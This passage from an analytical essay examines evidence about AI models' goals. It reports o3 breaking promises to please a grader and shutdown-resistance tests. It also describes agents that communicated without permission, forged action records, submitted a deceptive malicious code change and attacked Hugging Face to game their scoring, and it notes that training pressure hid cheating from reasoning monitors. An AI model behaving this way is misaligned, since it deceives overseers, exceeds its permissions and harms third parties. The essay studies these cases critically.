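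|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The leaders wanted the task finished in the condition where the late version broke its promise only 9% of the time, so a model that followed their wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap was also small in the early version and large in the late version in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any of the documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to be dishonest. Its behaviour changed most when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Perhaps it had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

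To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, whose training had led it to cheat on coding tests. On one style, this version favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

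All the evidence about how the gap grows comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no gap in a new model, they therefore couldn't tell whether the method had failed or the model wasn't reward-seeking.

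The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. The shutdown tests left a similar question open, because a model can try to stay on without valuing survival for its own sake.

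### What each explanation predicted

Both experiments work by finding a change for which rival explanations predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model values staying on for its own sake | Shutdown comes after the task | It still resists | No resistance in three models |
| The model is trying to finish its task | Shutdown comes after the task | It complies | It complied every time |
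| The model is trying to finish its task because its instructions conflict | Shutdown explicitly comes first | It complies | Full compliance in three models, but 2% resistance in Grok 4 with Palisade's strongest wording |
| The model does what its developers want | Swap the preferences of grader and leadership | It breaks more promises when the leadership wants the task finished | Late o3 did the opposite |
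| The model does what its grader rewards | Swap the preferences of grader and leadership | It breaks more promises when the grader wants the task finished | 87% against 9% in late o3 |

### The warning from ape-language research

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim only asked for an orange over and over. He may simply have kept signing until he got what he wanted.

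In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI *scheming* (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend) is repeating these mistakes, including relying on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Most accounts leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

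Another mistake is leaving out control conditions. Summerfield and colleagues say that shutdown tests often give models conflicting instructions, to answer as many questions as possible and to switch off. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. Nobody would call the model dangerous for wavering between the two. Similarly, the chimpanzees that misled a trainer seemed deceptive until someone considered that they might have learned a simpler rule.

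Summerfield and colleagues also object to mentalistic wording that the results don't support. They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone. Such wording was still common in 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes University of California researchers who suggested that models protecting other models from shutdown might show "something resembling AI solidarity". By contrast, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) calls a model's choice to keep running "self-preservation-like" but adds that this choice doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention.

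### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that the possible harm is too serious to wait for conclusive evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco long after its harms were apparent, but argue that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation as long as researchers don't describe it as strong. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many of the experiments are unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but still considers the behaviours concerning.

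Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI, unlike Nim, is improving quickly, and that waiting for every possible control has drawbacks. Researchers can also run experiments on AI models that they could not run on apes. With o3, Højmark and colleagues did roughly the equivalent of making two copies of Nim and giving them opposite beliefs about what his trainers wanted.

Gupta and colleagues cite Palisade's study as an example of missing controls. This is somewhat harsh, because Palisade reported rates instead of anecdotes and varied its instructions. But its results couldn't distinguish a will to survive from a drive to finish the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the control needed to do that by moving the shutdown to after the task, and the two teams' work together met the criticism.

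The contrastive experiment meets this standard better. It defines reward-seeking by how behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader, includes conflicts that don't involve the grader, and tests the method on models whose aims the researchers already knew. It also provides the kind of evidence that Gupta and colleagues require for claims about why a model does something, since it changes a possible cause and tests alternative explanations. The researchers still refer to the model's "beliefs" and say that it may "lie", but those words have a fairly clear basis here, because the late version of o3 acted differently depending on what it had learned about the grader. In one transcript, it also called its broken promise "explicit deception" before going ahead.

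## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: inferring what AI agents wanted

In the shutdown and reward-seeking tests, researchers could change what a model believed and run it again. This was impossible for most of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of them. Investigators had to infer what the agents wanted from the records they left.

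In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

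Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which means many agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible.

### What the agents seemed to be after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get a pass on tasks they couldn't solve. This differs from the obvious guess, which is that they wanted to steal the answers.

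Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote to themselves, since these models reason in text before they act. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. They used a language model to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
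| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, and 97 is not much more than 89. When the labelling model had to pick one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Some of those 30 may also have wanted the records to learn about scoring. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The 100 agents also don't provide 100 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all were copies of one model reading the same message board.

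How the agents divided their work supports the same conclusion. Before the attack, most activity on the board went into three projects: swapping the programs for easier ones, tampering with the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. All three were ways to make a cheat look like a real success. One agent that directed much of this work later asked others to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if the attack was only a means, although the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

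What agents gave up is perhaps better evidence of what they wanted than what they wrote, because an agent can claim to want something without giving anything up for it. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would tell the others something about the test. Other agents on the board urged one agent to end its run early, although it had a very large budget left. It agreed, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still hoped to pass, cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit. The agents therefore seem to have weighed helping the group against passing, and to have been more willing to help when they thought they had little left to lose.

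### A check that OpenAI never ran

The strongest evidence about motive comes from a mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent could have submitted the correct flag and passed.

They believed otherwise. They had read in their instructions that they would fail if they used any weakness except the specified one. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had found the flag another way.

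Much of what the agents did next followed from this belief. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to look for the first place the flag appeared. They warned some newcomers not to look at their flags. Poisoned agents searched for ways to erase the evidence, and recruiters urged them to join risky experiments, arguing that they had no score to lose.

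All this effort was pointless given how OpenAI really scored the test, but fairly sensible given what the agents believed. An explanation that mentions only the real scorer can't account for it, just as the fact that a house is empty can't explain why a burglar is tiptoeing through it. The agents had acquired their false belief by themselves, whereas Højmark and colleagues had to plant false beliefs in o3. However, this case had no comparison group of agents with the opposite belief.

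The agents' belief was oddly incomplete. They worried about the record of their actions but showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript would see both. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that training may have left the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning.

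It is also unclear how many agents acted on the belief to the end. Many runs stopped abruptly, probably because something external shut them down, and the investigators did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions. At least one agent seems to have decided to rely on the flag the group had worked out.

### How far to trust the records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could redact confidential information and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Their agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

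The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also produced about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. These problems weaken the table of motives in particular, because a model that sympathised with an agent could easily credit it with better reasons than it had. The evidence that the agents held a false belief about the scorer is stronger, since the belief also shows up in their messages and in the work they assigned one another.

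Some agents had altered the records too. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, where the command shown did not match what had happened. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that exposed a model's reasoning to pressure from its scoring, cheating-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the amount of cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model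 kept mentioning cheating about as often as before.

Someone who read only the reasoning from the first run would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. This is a good reason not to trust a model just because its reasoning shows no bad motives. There is less reason to doubt what the Hugging Face agents wrote, because OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of training and the agents described their cheating openly. The reasons they gave could still be incomplete or invented, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own arithmetic was.

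### Wanting, or trained patterns

The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends intentional descriptions of AI agents because they summarise a complicated pattern of behaviour and yield testable claims about what an agent would have done in different circumstances.

Both points apply well here. The short sentence "They wanted to pass, and believed that a scorer would read their records" covers warning newcomers, forging records, searching another company's files and ending one's own run early. These activities have little in common except what the agents hoped to get from them, so they come close to meeting Bennett's unity condition. The description also implies that if the agents had learned that only the flag mattered, most would have submitted it and stopped. And if they had found out how the scoring worked some other way, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face.

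A skeptic could reply that trained patterns are enough to explain all of this. Training had rewarded the models for succeeding at tasks, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that it had also taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. On this view, models trained this way will cheat and collaborate more when they face an impossible task and a board full of requests for help, whether or not they want anything.

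Some of the evidence fits this reply. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Many had no clear idea how it would help them and took up whatever job was open without much deliberation. One seemed to be going along with a crowd more than carrying out a plan. It acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

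But "trained patterns" explains little until someone specifies the pattern. If the pattern is "do whatever will earn a pass, given the evidence about the scoring", it restates the intentional explanation and adds where the disposition came from. A narrower pattern, such as "join in with what the others on the board are doing", is a competing explanation. It predicts that agents would have carried on attacking after learning that only the flag counted, as long as the others did. Researchers could test this with a similar model in a sealed environment. Until they do, wanting a pass seems to better explain the behaviour of the agents that planned the work on the scorer, and following the others may be enough to explain that of many that joined late.

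Many of the agents recognised that they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face, and one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and a third vetoed the idea as manipulative. So at least some agents could recognise a limit and keep to it. The investigators found only between three and six agents in all the transcripts that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the agents probably intended to get into Hugging Face as a means of getting a pass, even if they had no wish to harm the company.

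### Who started it?

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to talk to one another. The agent that set up the main message board had worked for hours on its task, concluded that it was impossible, and noticed that other agents were using the same system. It then posted a request for ideas. This message would count as self-initiated on Haggard's proposal, because it drew on hours of failed attempts and no single trigger prompted it.

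The evidence for self-initiated action is weaker for agents that joined the attack later. Many changed course soon after other agents announced a breakthrough on the board, and 25 of the 100 in the table mentioned an assignment. An agent that responds to an appeal can still act intentionally, as a driver does when braking for a child, but the appeal prompts the action.

On a stricter standard, even the first agent's message was not self-initiated, because it was trying to complete a task that OpenAI had given it. The philosopher Tom Cochrane defends a standard of this kind in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

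1. Mental states are about something, and perceiving or thinking about something is a task, that of picking out some part of the world.
2. A task is done to achieve a goal, so an AI system has a mind only if it has goals of its own.
3. The goals of AI agents come from the people who program and instruct them. Agents develop unexpected sub-goals, but these are "literally meaningless" apart from the human aims they serve.
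4. Agents have goals of their own because they care about things. Living things can do this because their mental activity develops out of the processes that keep them alive, and AI has no such connection to life.

The first premise is doubtful. A worry that keeps someone awake may be about tomorrow's exam even though she is trying not to think about it. Cochrane could answer that some process in her is still carrying out a task, but the second premise requires the task to be hers, and that is no longer clear.

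To support the third premise, Cochrane compares an agent's sub-goals to a footballer's attempt to run past a defender, which makes no sense without the larger goal of scoring. The larger goal does explain why the run is worth making. But the footballer runs past the defender on purpose even if she is only playing because her father makes her. Likewise, an assistant who books a train for her boss does so intentionally, though her goal is borrowed. So even if all the agents' goals were borrowed, their actions could still have been intentional.

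OpenAI had asked each agent to break into its own program, but some agents ruined their own chances of doing so to help others. Their behaviour makes it harder to say that every sub-goal served an assigned aim. Cochrane could reply that training had made them collaborative, so the goal of helping others came from people too. But OpenAI did not want its agents to help one another cheat. If a goal counts as human because human training produced it, even when no human wanted the agent to have it, the premise is only about what caused the goal.

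Human goals also have outside causes. People get their hunger from evolution, their first language and often their religion from their parents, and some of their ambitions from advertisements. If every goal with an outside cause were borrowed, nobody would have goals of their own. A goal must be a person's own because of something about how they relate to it now, and Cochrane's fourth premise is an attempt to identify what that is.

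That premise has some appeal, because a person who buys a sandwich at lunchtime will feel worse if she doesn't eat it, and it is hard to identify anything similar that an ExploitGym agent lost by failing. But people also care about things that do nothing to keep them alive, and a hunger striker risks death for something she cares about. Cochrane can say that the striker's ability to care still grew out of the processes of life. That may be true, but it describes how caring arose in animals and doesn't show that caring can't arise in another way.

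In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026), also a philosopher, accepts Cochrane's conclusion about present systems but not the restriction to living things. Shea holds that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but that these are currently imposed from outside. He thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own without being biological, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. This position is easier to defend than Cochrane's because it doesn't have to rule out every future machine.

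One possible hint would be a goal that an agent keeps from one task to the next. The tendency to band together is a better candidate than the wish to fool ExploitGym's scorer, which would have had no point outside that test. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. But each time, the agents may have done so only because it helped with their current task.

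### Choosing a goal

Researchers can look for goals of this kind more directly by giving models no particular goal and letting them choose. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions:

1. The player picks one of six potions to make. Some need two ingredients in the right order and others need four.
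2. The player picks the ingredients and finds out whether the recipe was correct. Some potions share hidden patterns, so solving one can help with another.
3. After a short practice, the player does this 144 times, with a free choice of potion each time.
4. A surprise test then asks for the recipes of all six potions, and of two new ones that the player can work out from the others.

The people got no extra reward for learning recipes, so most of their effort seems to have come from their own interest. They tended to learn one potion after another and then go back over those they knew. They got the recipe right 40% of the time while learning, and 64% of the time when tested on the six original potions.

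GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they kept repeating a recipe that worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro played most like a person. It explored, returned to potions in cycles and got nearly full marks on the six original potions. Each model played 50 times, and its games varied much less than different people's did. Asking GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the human participants made little difference.

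Most of the models also favoured whichever potion came first in the list, which people did not. GPT-5 showed no such preference, and Qwen favoured later potions. The researchers had varied the order, so when a model's choice followed it, the layout of the prompt determined the model's goal. That counts against the idea that these choices expressed the model's own goals.

Repeating a successful recipe is harder to interpret. Molinaro and colleagues regard it as a sign of *reward hacking*, exploiting a known way to get good feedback, although nobody had asked the models to succeed as often as possible. A model that prefers repeated success even in a game that doesn't call for it might be said to have a goal, similar to the Hugging Face agents' goal of getting a pass. The repetition could equally be a habit left over from training. Changing the value of success would help to distinguish a goal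 from a habit, as devaluation does with rats.

The study's main question was whether language models can stand in for people, but a creature could choose very differently from people and still have goals of its own. The models are also no longer current, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When they prompted GPT-5 and Qwen to think step by step, the drop between the game and the test shrank somewhat. Even in the freest choice in the game, the models picked from a list of six potions because they were prompted to, and a model that wanted something else could not choose it.
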